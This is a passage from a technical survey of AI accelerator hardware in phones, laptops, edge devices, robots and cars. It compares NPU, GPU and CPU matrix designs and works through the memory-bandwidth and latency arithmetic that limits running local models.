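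Newer manufacturing has made room for these additions. According to TSMC figures that 권 cites, the company's 2-nanometer process fits at least 15 percent more transistors into the same area than its 3-nanometer process. An unchanged circuit would take up about 13 percent less space.

### Matrix instructions in the CPU

Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension 2, or SME2, is a set of CPU instructions for multiplying matrices. Developers have to compile their code to use the new instructions, but unlike with Hexagon, they don't need to prepare a fixed graph or call another processor.

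The CPU cores share the SME2 hardware, and Arm's 2025 designs had one SME2 unit per group of cores. The new generation, led by the C2-Ultra core, can have two, and Arm's reference design raises their maximum clock from 2 GHz to 3 GHz (Triggs, 2026, *Is the AI chip dead?*). Twice as many units at 1.5 times the speed would triple the peak rate, but Arm promises at most a 1.7-fold gain on AI models. Triggs notes that a second unit helps only when software can split up the work. Memory speed probably limits the gain as well.

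Arm has tried to reduce the load on memory with lookup-table instructions that expand compact weights inside the CPU. Hao and colleagues use a table in a similar way on Hexagon.

In Arm's own tests of its design, the delay in turning speech into text fell by 40 percent, and the time a language model takes to produce its first token improved by 25 percent. Searching stored information about the user's preferences and past requests was 41 percent faster. Results in phones will depend on the options each chipmaker chooses.

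Triggs expects the C2-Ultra to appear in new Samsung Exynos and MediaTek Dimensity chips around the turn of 2027. Xiaomi's XRING O3 already combines two SME2 units with Arm's 2025 cores, and MediaTek lists SME2 for the Dimensity 9500. Qualcomm designs its own CPU cores, which support the first version of SME but not SME2. According to TechSpot, Apple instead added neural accelerators to all six of the A20 Pro's CPU cores.

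### Which block gets which job

Both of Qualcomm's Gen 6 chips run the lightest jobs on a separate part of the chip, the Sensing Hub, which has two "micro NPUs" that process sound and sensor data continuously at low power. They can run models with up to 200 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Qualcomm's 30-billion-parameter example. Listening for a voice command is a typical task. Peddie describes a more ambitious one, Personal Scribe, which builds a map of the user's life from messages, emails and phone conversations. Qualcomm says this processing stays on the phone.

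The main NPU runs larger jobs. Apple uses its Neural Engines for AI models and for computational photography, which combines and corrects images after the camera captures them. Qualcomm now promotes Hexagon mainly for agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using other apps and tools.

Apple says the accelerators in its CPU are for low-latency work, where the user would notice even a short delay. Small calculations can finish sooner on the CPU because they avoid the kind of call overhead that Li and colleagues measured on Hexagon.

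For running language models, Qualcomm recommends its NPU, Apple points outside developers to the GPU, and Arm advertises faster responses from the CPU. These recommendations partly reflect what each company sells. Arm, for example, sells CPU and GPU designs, which chipmakers such as MediaTek combine with their own NPUs. Apple makes its own CPU, GPU and NPU, so its preference for the GPU is more informative. It also matches Bryngelson's finding that the GPU decoded faster than the Neural Engine on the older M1.

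### How far down the price range it reaches

The newest hardware is expensive. The A20 Pro's dual engine comes in three high-end iPhones, including the iPhone 18 Pro, which starts at $1,199 in the United States. Qualcomm reserves its Matrix Cores and larger NPU memory for the Extreme. Triggs doubts that many phones will soon offer models large enough to need that memory.

NPUs themselves are much more common. Every iPhone released since 2017 has had one, and Qualcomm's second-tier chips keep most of the flagship design. Qualcomm's *Product Brief Snapdragon 8 Gen 5* lists 6 scalar units, compared with 12 in the flagship Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, but the same 8 vector units, 1 accelerator and number formats. Scalar units mainly run control code, so having half as many doesn't necessarily halve a model's speed. The two NPUs may still differ in ways the unit counts don't cover, such as clock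 speed or scratchpad size.

MediaTek also advertises AI features on chips below its top model. In January 2026 it announced the Dimensity 9500s and 8500 for what it calls flagship and premium phones. It promotes the range for removing objects from photos, extending pictures beyond their edges, and summarizing calls, meetings and files. These features need much smaller AI models than the ones Qualcomm intends for the Extreme.

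The CPUs in cheaper phones are likely to contribute less to AI processing. Arm's reference design for budget devices has two mid-size C2-Pro cores and four small C2-Nano cores, which are nearly the same as their 2025 predecessors. Chipmakers decide whether to include SME2, and Triggs expects it mostly in the most expensive chips.

### Qualcomm's plan for a separate AI chip

Qualcomm plans to announce an AI coprocessor for phones and tablets at the Mobile World Congress trade show in March 2027. It would be a second chip alongside the Snapdragon. Simons reports that Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, revealed the plan at an investor conference in late 2026. Qualcomm has given no specifications, price or release date, and hasn't named a phone that will use the chip.

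Amon said Qualcomm developed the coprocessor because AI companies had asked for one. He said some of those building the most advanced models want to run a 100-billion-parameter model on a phone by 2028, with "all-day battery life". Constantin (2026) had reported the same request in October, in *Cristiano Amon*. Amon didn't name the companies, and he has a product to sell, so his account is weak evidence of how much demand there is.

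The design relies on what Qualcomm calls high-bandwidth compute, which places processing circuits close to the memory. The feed-forward matrix from the earlier Hexagon example shows why this could help. During decode, the chip fetches 9.4 MB of weights to multiply them by one row of 2,048 activations, producing 8,192 outputs. At 16 bits each, the activations and outputs total only about 20 KB. If circuits next to the memory did the whole multiplication, only the activations and outputs would have to travel between the memory and the main processor, which is about 460 times less data.

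A 100-billion-parameter model would need some improvement of this kind. With 4-bit weights, it is 50 GB. At the 60 GB per second that Hao and colleagues measured through Hexagon's DMA engine, reading all the weights once takes 0.8 seconds, so the phone would produce little more than one token per second. A mixture-of-experts model that used a tenth of its weights for each token could reach about 12 tokens per second at the same memory speed. Amon didn't say which type of model the companies want to run.

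However, near-memory computing doesn't reduce how much memory a model needs. Cai and colleagues tested their largest model on phones with 16 GB of DRAM. Even with 2-bit weights, the lowest precision Hexagon supports, a 100-billion-parameter model would take up 25 GB, not counting the operating system and apps.

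## The AI hardware in laptop chips

Chipmakers decide how fast to make a phone's NPU, but Microsoft sets a minimum speed for Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computer with extra AI features. It announced the class in May 2024, and the first models went on sale on June 18, according to TechSpot. Microsoft's *Minimum system requirements* lists 16 GB of DRAM, 256 GB of storage and an approved chip with an NPU of at least 40 TOPS.

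The main argument for requiring an NPU was that it uses less power. Just before the launch, Bajarin and Weinbach (2024) wrote in *The NPU* that GPUs run AI models quickly but draw much more power than NPUs. They expected GPUs to handle short bursts of work and NPUs to handle models that run constantly in the background.

At first, only Qualcomm's Snapdragon X, at 45 TOPS, qualified. The NPU in Intel's Meteor Lake, from late 2023, reached about 11 TOPS, and AMD's best reached about 16. In September 2024, Microsoft extended the category to new Intel and AMD chips, whose NPUs reached 48 and 50 TOPS respectively.

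Progress then slowed. The NPU in Intel's 2026 chip, Panther Lake, reaches at most 50 TOPS, and AMD rates the NPUs in its Ryzen AI 300 and Ryzen AI Max PRO chips at up to 55. Windows gives chipmakers little reason to go further. In December 2025, a Microsoft employee wrote in a public discussion that none of the Copilot+ features released by then needed more than the minimum hardware.

### What Copilot+ requires now, and what it runs

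Microsoft's developer documentation still defines a Copilot+ PC as one with an NPU capable of at least 40 TOPS, at least 16 GB of memory and one of a specific set of chips.

In June 2026 Microsoft itself began selling computers that don't meet the Copilot+ standard. TechSpot's *Microsoft is selling new 8GB Surface laptops* (2026) lists the tablet at $849 and the laptop at $949. Both have a Snapdragon X Plus, whose NPU is fast enough, but only half the required memory. Three months later Microsoft left the Copilot+ name off new Surface laptops that do meet the requirements, as Morales (2026) reported in *Microsoft quietly drops Copilot+ branding from its new laptops after two years*.

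The name was confusing anyway, because the Copilot chatbot doesn't need a Copilot+ PC. Digital Trends explains that it works on any Windows 11 computer with an internet connection. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs* lists the main features that do use the NPU:

- Recall saves an image of the screen every few seconds and lets the user search the images by description. It is off by default.
- Click to Do suggests actions for text or pictures on the screen.
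- Improved Windows search finds files from a description of their contents.
- Live Captions translates speech from more than 40 languages into English. Ordinary Windows 11 PCs can caption speech but not translate it this way.
- Windows Studio Effects blurs the background in video calls, keeps the speaker in the frame and corrects eye contact.

Recall, captions and camera effects can run for hours, which is the kind of work Bajarin and Weinbach had in mind.

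Windows also includes Phi Silica, a small language model that summarizes and rewrites text. According to Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components*, it runs entirely on the device and uses speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. The NPU therefore does more arithmetic for each weight it reads.

Some of the image tools partly depend on the cloud. The components page describes generating images on the device without sending the prompt or picture to a server. Microsoft's business page adds that Image Creator in the Photos app needs an internet connection to reach "cloud services that help ensure the responsible use of AI". Both statements can be true only if the laptop generates the image and the cloud service does its checks without receiving the prompt or picture.

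Since June 2026, other companies' apps have depended less on the NPU. Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) announced that apps could run speech recognition on CPUs as well as NPUs, and the built-in language model on suitable GPUs. TechSpot reports that the minimum GPU is an NVIDIA RTX 30-series card with 6 GB of memory. The GPU version was experimental at first. Microsoft's setup instructions call for test builds of Windows, and WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Tests Phi Silica for Windows AI on Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that the GPU version lacks speculative decoding and prompt compression. Recall and Click to Do remain exclusive to Copilot+ PCs.

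Microsoft is also preparing a larger model, Aion 1.0 Plan, which can use tools and manage files. It has 14 billion parameters, so even with 4-bit weights it would occupy about 7 GB, nearly half the minimum memory of a Copilot+ PC. Microsoft promises it only for "capable devices".

### AMD's grid and Intel's tiles

AMD and Intel reached similar TOPS figures with very different designs. AMD's XDNA design is a grid of small processors. The Ryzen AI 300 has 32, arranged in four rows and eight columns. Each processor runs its own program and has a vector unit for multiply-accumulates and 64 KB of scratchpad memory. Each column has a 512 KB memory block that receives data from DRAM and distributes it to the processors.

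Take the feed-forward matrix from the Hexagon example, with 2,048 × 8,192 weights, and a prompt of 256 tokens. Suppose all the numbers have 8 bits. One way to divide the work is:

1. The software cuts the activations and the weights into squares of 64 × 64 numbers, or 4 KB each.
2. Each row of processors takes 64 of the tokens, and each column of processors takes 64 of the 8,192 outputs. Together, the 32 processors work on 256 tokens and 512 outputs.
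3. The memory blocks send one square of activations along each row, where eight processors receive it, and one square of weights along each column, where four receive it. Every processor multiplies its two squares and adds the result to its running totals.
4. After 32 such steps, the processors have covered all 2,048 inputs and their totals are final. They send the results back and start on the next 512 outputs. The whole matrix takes 16 rounds.

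The saving comes from step 3. The 32 processors need two squares each, 64 in all, but the memory blocks read only 12 (four of activations and eight of weights). Each processor's scratchpad also has ample room for double buffering. Two pairs of input squares take 16 KB and the running totals, at 32 bits each, take another 16 KB, so together they fill half of the scratchpad.

Neighboring processors can also pass partial sums directly to each other, so the software can split one long sum among several of them. This helps when a matrix has many inputs but few outputs.

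Intel uses a few large units instead. Panther Lake's NPU has three compute tiles, each with 4,096 8-bit MAC units, two vector processors and 1.5 MB of scratchpad. For the same job, the software could give each tile about a third of the outputs. The activations for 256 tokens take up 512 KB, so each tile can keep a full copy in its scratchpad while the DMA engine loads that tile's share of the weights in pieces. The tiles don't have to exchange data during the multiplication. The vector processors handle steps such as softmax, much as they do on Hexagon.

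Intel's compiler has fewer decisions to make than AMD's, which has to choose where each piece of work runs, plan the routes between processors and make sure the data arrives on time. But AMD's grid is easier to share. Windows can give a few columns to a webcam effect and the rest to a language model, so neither has to wait for the other.

Panther Lake's NPU has the same number of MAC units as Intel's 2024 NPU, but in three tiles instead of six. This saved space on the chip but halved the number of vector processors, from 12 to 6. Having fewer vector processors could slow down attention, where the vector work already takes longer than the matrix work on phones with Qualcomm chips.

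### Qualcomm and Apple

Qualcomm's *A Smarter PC that Gets Things Done* lists the Snapdragon X2 Elite's NPU at up to 80 TOPS, twice Microsoft's minimum. The NPU is related to the Hexagon NPU in phones but is larger.

Qualcomm also advertises a fivefold lead on the Geekbench AI benchmark over two Intel chips, an AMD chip and Apple's M4. It ran the test in September 2025 on its own reference design, and the competing chips all predate Intel's Panther Lake and Apple's M5. One of the Intel chips has a 48-TOPS NPU, so peak arithmetic speed accounts for less than a twofold difference. The rest of the lead must come from other parts of the design or from how well the benchmark's software uses each NPU.

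Apple doesn't have to meet Microsoft's standard, which the M4's 38 TOPS would have narrowly missed. With the M5, introduced in October 2025, Apple focused on the GPU, adding a neural accelerator to every core. The M6 has two Neural Engines, like the A20 Pro, so Apple is now expanding both the Neural Engine and the GPU's AI hardware.

### Large shared memory and a strong GPU

People who run large models at home mostly ignore the NPU and buy machines with a powerful GPU and a lot of memory that the GPU can use. A consumer graphics card has its own fast memory, but rarely more than 32 GB. A model with 120 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at 4 bits per weight. In a computer with 128 GB of shared memory, the GPU can use the whole model.

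Apple's Max chips made this kind of machine popular. AMD followed in 2025 with the Ryzen AI Max, which combines 16 CPU cores and an unusually large built-in GPU with up to 128 GB of memory. It also powers the Ryzen AI Halo, AMD's small desktop computer for developers. These chips have wider connections to memory than ordinary laptop chips, which speeds up decode.

NVIDIA's RTX Spark, announced at the Computex trade show in 2026, brought the same approach to Windows laptops with NVIDIA's own GPU. Windows Latest (2026) reports that the GPU has 6,144 CUDA cores and, in the highest configuration, delivers 1 petaflop of AI computing, or 1,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS). It compares this with the 80 TOPS of Qualcomm's best laptop NPU. The real gap is probably smaller. If the petaflop is for sparse 4-bit numbers, like the Jetson T5000's top rating, RTX Spark would reach about 250 TOPS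 on dense 8-bit numbers, roughly three times Qualcomm's figure.

*Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026) reports that the first RTX Spark laptops were due to ship on October 16. Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra starts at $2,599, and Microsoft says that with 128 GB of memory it can run models of more than 120 billion parameters. Microsoft also plans to optimize DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, for these computers. At 4 bits per weight the model would need 142 GB, so it fits in 128 GB only at about 3 bits or fewer.

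Microsoft claims that RTX Spark PCs produce a language model's first token about twice as fast as Apple's M5 Pro and generate images about four times as fast. But the M5 Pro isn't Apple's strongest laptop chip, and buyers choosing a computer for large models would be more likely to consider a Max.

The NPU in such a machine shares memory with the GPU, so in principle it could run the same models, but it has little to offer here. Decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and the GPU can usually use at least as much of it as the NPU can. Low power use, an NPU's main advantage, matters less when the machine is plugged in. Software is probably the biggest obstacle. Enthusiasts like to try new open-weight models within days of their release, and programs such as llama.cpp run them well on GPUs, but an NPU often needs a version compiled for that particular chip.

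RTX Spark still includes an NPU. Windows Latest reports that Microsoft privately told Ryan Shrout, president of the testing firm Signal65, that the Surface Laptop Ultra has one and qualifies as a Copilot+ PC. An NPU is useful even alongside a large GPU, which would waste power on small tasks such as blurring the background of a video call.

### Matrix instructions for laptop CPUs

AMD and Intel also plan to make their CPUs better at AI with AI Compute Extensions (ACE), which will add matrix instructions to x86, the instruction set both companies' processors use. Android Authority's *Your next CPU could be the biggest AI upgrade in years* (2026) describes ACE as an extension of the existing AVX vector instructions, with support for 4-bit integers and two 16-bit floating-point formats. ACE resembles the SME2 instructions in Arm's phone processors.

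Android Authority expects CPUs to remain much slower than large GPUs, but easier to program. With ACE, a developer could write one version of a program for both AMD and Intel processors. Existing laptops can't gain ACE instructions through an update, so developers will need a slower fallback for older machines for years, much as they now do for PCs without an NPU.

### Do buyers and software use the NPU?

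Microsoft's best evidence is scale. According to Millward, Pavan Davuluri, who runs Microsoft's Windows and devices business, said in October 2026 that Copilot+ PCs make up more than 40 percent of the laptops that manufacturers are building for business, or tens of millions a year. Davuluri also said that Windows PCs run more than 2 trillion inferences per month locally, for search, imaging, video calls and other features.

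The first figure reflects supply more than demand, because a company that replaces old laptops with current ones will get many NPUs whether it wants them or not.

An inference can be as small as processing one video frame. If 50 million PCs contributed to the total of 2 trillion inferences per month, each would run 40,000, which a camera effect processing 30 frames per second would reach in about 22 minutes. The total is therefore consistent with people using the NPU for little besides video calls. It also counts everything that runs locally, which may include work on CPUs and GPUs.

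Microsoft also advertises savings of up to five hours per user per week. The number comes from a 2025 study that Microsoft commissioned from Forrester, which projected the benefits for a composite company with 2,000 employees rather than measuring them in real offices.

Evidence about other software is thin. Qualcomm names Word, Zoom and Photoshop among the programs that use on-device AI, but on-device AI can also run on the CPU or GPU. In *The NPU Will Be the Workhorse of the AI PC*, an undated editorial for the research firm TechInsights, Mcgrath estimates that AI work on PCs is split about equally among the CPU, GPU and NPU. Mcgrath expects the NPU to take over most of it as developers gain experience. But developers have one less reason to learn to use the NPU now that Microsoft has opened its language model to GPUs.

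Tom's Hardware (2026) cites a research firm's finding from 2024 that people bought AI PCs because they needed a new computer and those were the machines on sale, not because they wanted the AI features. That was the first year of Copilot+, before many of the features had arrived, so the finding may be out of date. But Microsoft's recent behavior suggests that demand stayed weak. It left the Copilot+ brand off its own new laptops, and APH Networks' *At Build 2026, Microsoft Sent a Clear Message* (2026), a repost from PC Mag, reports that Microsoft didn't mention Copilot+ PCs at its main developer conference. The only person there who brought up their features with the writer was a protester, who pointed to the backlash against Recall.

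Some reviewers see the absence of these features as an advantage. Endicott (2026) argues in *Why Microsoft's cheapest new Surfaces might accidentally be its best* that the 8 GB models run Windows more efficiently because they have no AI processes in the background.

Microsoft is trying again with what it calls hybrid intelligence. *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs* (Bowden, 2026) describes new Windows features, arriving after "a period of stagnation", that can run either on the device or in the cloud. In its October announcement, reproduced in *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, Microsoft adds that Copilot itself will be able to use local models. The NPU could then run tasks that people already give Copilot, though Microsoft could also send much of that work to the GPU.

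## Accelerators in cars, robots, cameras and sensors

AI accelerators outside phones and laptops range from NPUs that use a few milliwatts to car computers that use hundreds of watts. Cars and robots have to finish each calculation before a fixed deadline, whereas a laptop user can wait an extra second for a summary. The table gives one current product for each class of machine.

| Used in | Product | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Peak rate (trillions per second) |
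|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, wearables | Arm Ethos-U85 | depends on the chip | depends on the chip | milliwatts | 4 (INT8) |
| Cameras, small boards | Hailo-10H | 4 or 8 GB | about 17 GB/s (estimate) | 2.5 W typical | 40 (INT4), 20 (INT8) |
| Robots | NVIDIA Jetson T5000 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | 1,035 (dense FP4), 517 (dense FP8) |
| Cars | NVIDIA Drive AGX Thor kit | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 350 W for the whole kit | 2,000 (FP4), 1,000 (INT8) |

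### From milliwatts to a few watts

Arm licenses the Ethos-U85 design to makers of microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips in appliances and sensors. Arm's *Accelerate Edge AI Innovation* lists versions with 128 to 2,048 MAC units and gives a peak of 4 TOPS at 1 GHz for the largest.

The design also supports transformers. Arm states that every operator in TinyLlama, a small language model, runs entirely on the NPU (xpu.pub, 2024). But a typical microcontroller can't hold the model, because its 1.1 billion parameters take up 550 MB at 4 bits each and most microcontrollers have a few megabytes of memory at best. A device maker would have to add DRAM, and reading it would use up much of the power that such a small NPU saves.

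The Hailo-10H is a separate chip on a small plug-in card and, unlike a phone's NPU, has its own DRAM. Hailo lists 4 or 8 GB, and UP Board's *Immersive generative AI experience on the edge* gives the memory speed as 4,266 million transfers per second. If each transfer carries 32 bits, the bandwidth is about 17 GB per second. That would limit a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights to at most 23 tokens per second, however fast the multipliers are.

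Raspberry Pi (2026) sells the chip on an add-on board for its small computers and suggests using it for offline process control, facilities management and robotics. In *Raspberry Pi's new AI HAT adds 8GB of RAM for local LLMs*, Geerling found the board hard to recommend because a Raspberry Pi with 16 GB of its own memory runs language models faster while using a few more watts. This is probably because the accelerator's memory is about as fast as the Pi's, so its extra arithmetic speed does little to speed up decode.

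Accelerators of this size suit cameras better because vision networks depend less on memory speed. Google's Coral modules and Ambarella's camera chips serve the same market.

### Robot and car computers

NVIDIA's Thor computers do most of their AI work on a GPU rather than an NPU. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists 2,560 GPU cores and 96 matrix units for the Jetson T5000, the robot version. NVIDIA (2025) advertises 1,000 INT8 TOPS for the car version. This is close to the Jetson's sparse INT8 figure, which counts skipped multiplications, so the car figure probably counts them too.

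In July 2026 NVIDIA announced a smaller robot module, the T3000, for early 2027. *英伟达发布多款物理AI产品，两款机器人计算模组明年上市* (郑, 2026) gives its power as 70 watts. The T3000 has a quarter of the T5000's memory and less than half its peak FP4 rate, but NVIDIA says it runs language and robot models about as fast. This is plausible because both modules have the same memory bandwidth. The smaller memory also saves money while DRAM is expensive. NVIDIA reports that the robot makers UBTech and Agile Robots cut their software's memory use by up to 15 GB, which let them switch from a 64 GB module to a 32 GB one.

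Tesla designs its own chips. Its current cars use AI4, which has about 16 GB of memory, according to *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip* (Alvarez, 2026). The next chip, AI5, will have about ten times AI4's raw computing power, according to *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Reports differ on how much memory AI5 has. HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026) reported in October that Tesla had reduced it to 72 GB. *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) still gave about 96 GB in November, which may be the older plan. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* notes that Tesla hasn't disclosed the width of the memory connection, so outsiders can't calculate the bandwidth.

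Tesla's AI5 chip should enter production in the second quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Musk said in November that the first chips would go to Optimus robots and Tesla's training clusters, while its cars stay on AI4. His claim that AI4 is "enough to solve superhuman driving" is a forecast.

Most carmakers buy their chips instead. NVIDIA's competitors in this market include Mobileye, Qualcomm and China's Horizon Robotics.

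### How the demands differ from a phone's

A car's cameras send images for as long as it drives, whereas a phone's NPU is idle for most of the day. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 driving model receives images from four cameras ten times per second. If the computer takes more than a tenth of a second to process each set, it falls behind and has to skip some, so the slowest runs matter more than the average. Developers can divide the GPU in NVIDIA's Thor chip into isolated parts and reserve one for critical tasks such as control, so that less urgent work doesn't delay them.

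Cars and outdoor cameras also get much hotter and colder than phones. Hailo rates its module for −40 to 85 °C. NVIDIA's in-vehicle development kit works only between 0 and 45 °C, which is enough for a test car but not for one parked in hot sun or a northern winter. Vibration can loosen connectors and crack solder joints, so NVIDIA's kit uses automotive-grade connectors.

Many cars stay on the road for more than a decade, so carmakers have to write new software for old chips. For example, any new version of Tesla's driving model for existing cars with the AI4 computer has to fit in its 16 GB of memory.

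Accelerators in cars differ from those in phones and laptops mainly in their need for functional safety, which means keeping a system safe when a part of it fails. The main standard for cars, ISO 26262, grades hazards from A (lowest) to D (highest), according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent an accident. For the higher grades, the hardware has to catch a larger share of its own faults.

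A common way to detect a processor fault is to run the same instructions on two cores and compare the results. If the results differ, one core has failed, though the comparison doesn't show which one, and the system switches to a backup or a safe stop. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits. NVIDIA's car kit also has a separate safety microcontroller from Renesas. Such a chip typically checks that the main processor is still responding and takes action if it isn't.

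These measures don't detect when a network running correctly on healthy hardware fails to recognize a pedestrian. To deal with such errors, Waymo's robotaxis use a second AI-based system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that break them, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

### What fits into 100 milliseconds

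At 30 meters per second (108 km/h), a car travels 3 meters in 100 milliseconds. Suppose that a box falls off a truck ahead and the car has 100 milliseconds to start braking. The time might divide up like this:

| Step | Time | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| Camera takes and sends the image | 20 ms | 0.6 m |
| Network finds the box and predicts its motion | 40 ms | 1.2 m |
| Planner chooses to brake and checks the new path | 15 ms | 0.45 m |
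| Brakes begin to respond | 25 ms | 0.75 m |

The budget leaves out some delays. At ten images per second, a box that appears just after one image might not be captured for almost 100 milliseconds, which adds as much as 3 meters of travel. The brakes also need time to reach full force.

A remote server would have to fit both directions of a radio link into the network's 40 milliseconds. The best published delays come from the links between robotaxis and the people who assist them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its centers in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The round trip to a US center therefore takes about 300 milliseconds, excluding any time spent processing the image, and the car travels 9 meters in that time.

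A server near the road could respond faster than that, since Waymo's links carry video over long distances to human staff. But the link would have to meet the deadline for every image, not just on average. May Mobility, another robotaxi company, reported a typical one-way delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. If the connection dropped for one second, the car would travel 30 meters without guidance. The car would need an onboard model that could take over at any moment, and a model that capable might as well drive all the time.

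The amount of data is a further obstacle. One 8-megapixel camera that takes ten images per second at 12 bits per pixel produces almost a gigabit per second. Compression would reduce the rate, but it takes time and loses detail.

### How robots combine slow and fast models

Many new robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and produces movements. These models are usually too slow to control motors directly. Figure's *Helix*, for a humanoid robot, therefore splits the work between two networks:

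- A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters runs 7 to 9 times per second. It turns the camera image, the robot's position and the instruction into one list of numbers that represents the goal.
- A much smaller network with 80 million parameters runs 200 times per second. It combines the latest goal with new sensor data and sets targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head.

The large model writes each new goal into shared memory, and the small model reads the latest goal there without waiting for a new one. The small model sends 22 to 29 commands for every new goal. If a cup starts to slip, it can adjust the grip while the large model is still processing an older image. Each model has its own GPU, so neither can slow down the other. Figure also trained the small model with goals that lag behind the images, to match the delay on the real robot.

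One large network couldn't do both jobs because it would need too much memory bandwidth. With 8-bit weights, reading 7 billion of them nine times per second takes 63 GB per second. Reading them 200 times per second would take 1,400 GB per second, about five times what Jetson Thor provides.

Figure later added a third network, which its *Introducing Helix 02* describes as a 10-million-parameter controller that runs 1,000 times per second and handles balance and contact for the whole body. In the company's video, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher over four minutes, with no human help. The Decoder points out that Figure published no error rates and didn't say how many attempts the footage took.

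In independent tests for *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open robot models, one of them in two configurations, on the Jetson AGX Thor. A single run took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds, and model size explained only 9 percent of the variation. The main factor was how many steps a model needs to produce its actions. VLA-0, which writes its actions out as 208 text tokens, took 53 times as long as GR00T N1.7, a slightly smaller model that refines a whole sequence of actions together in a few steps.

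Only 10 of the 19 configurations produced actions fast enough for the test's simulator, which carries out 20 per second. This standard is lenient because it divides the running time by the number of actions. The model π0.5, for example, plans 50 actions at once. *EagleVLA* (2026) reports that this takes about 1.4 seconds on the older Jetson Orin, or 28 milliseconds per action, which would pass. But the robot would need at least 1.4 seconds to react to anything new. *EagleVLA* shortens this delay by running the large vision-language part once and the smaller action part several times.

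Better software can make models run much faster on the same chip. Xu and colleagues used compilation, specialized software and lower-precision numbers to make π0.5 run 7.2 times as fast on Thor. GR00T N1.7 ran 2.6 times as fast. Preparing images on the CPU then took 39 percent of its running time, up from 12 percent, and a faster GPU wouldn't shorten that step.

Researchers disagree about how much of the delay memory causes. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) calculates that π0, a related model, could run 19 times per second on Thor, with memory bandwidth limiting every part of it. Xu and colleagues measured real programs and found that bandwidth limits the action steps, but that inefficient software holds image processing and long prompts to 6 to 42 percent of what the hardware allows. Their measurements are better evidence of what limits today's robots, while the calculation shows what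 better software could achieve.

Drones need the same division of work. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) runs one model at two speeds on a Jetson AGX Orin. The model produces a steering command in 51 milliseconds and a scene description in about 150 to 165 milliseconds. The software gives steering priority and produces descriptions in the background. Processing the images and instruction takes 48 of the 51 milliseconds, so shortening the steering command would barely reduce the delay.

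### What runs on board and what still goes to servers

Waymo's cars make driving decisions on board and split the work in a similar way. A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle or a police officer directing traffic. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and can't judge space well enough on their own. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gave the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car.

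The best models are still too large to run in a car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller ones to imitate them, and uses only the smaller ones to drive.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses a path, drove a test car through city traffic without human intervention. It takes 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, just under the usual limit of 100. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* that preparing the images alone took about 250 milliseconds on the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. They cut the total time by up to 69 percent, partly by using one piece of reasoning for several candidate paths.

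Alpamayo 2, from June 2026, has 32 billion parameters, which would take up 16 GB with 4-bit weights. If the model uses all of them for each token, Drive Thor would need at least 59 milliseconds per token of reasoning, so two tokens would exceed the limit. A carmaker would have to shrink the model or run it as the slow half of a split system.

Training, simulation and the review of recorded drives take place on servers. Waymo also keeps updating the detailed maps its cars use. None of this has to happen within a fraction of a second, so a car can keep driving through a short loss of signal.

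Self-driving cars still get remote help from people in unclear situations. Waymo says its staff give advice, which the car can reject, and never drive the car. In February 2026 it had about 70 staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, far too few to drive the cars remotely but enough to help often. Waymo's cars gave about 400,000 rides a week, so the staff could have spent an average of up to 1.8 minutes on each. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their staff intervene.

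Tesla told the senator's office that Tesla employees can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 meters during a 300-millisecond signal round trip, compared with 9 meters at highway speed. If the connection fails, robotaxis typically pull over and wait.

The companies also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board has found at least one case that casts doubt on this. A remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

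## How memory sets the size and speed of a local model

The capacity of a device's DRAM limits how large a language model can fit, and its bandwidth limits how fast the model can generate text. Each limit takes one line of arithmetic to calculate, and together they are a better guide than the TOPS rating to what a phone or laptop can run.

### The two formulas

While it runs, a model takes up

bytes = parameters × bits per weight / 8 + KV cache + activations

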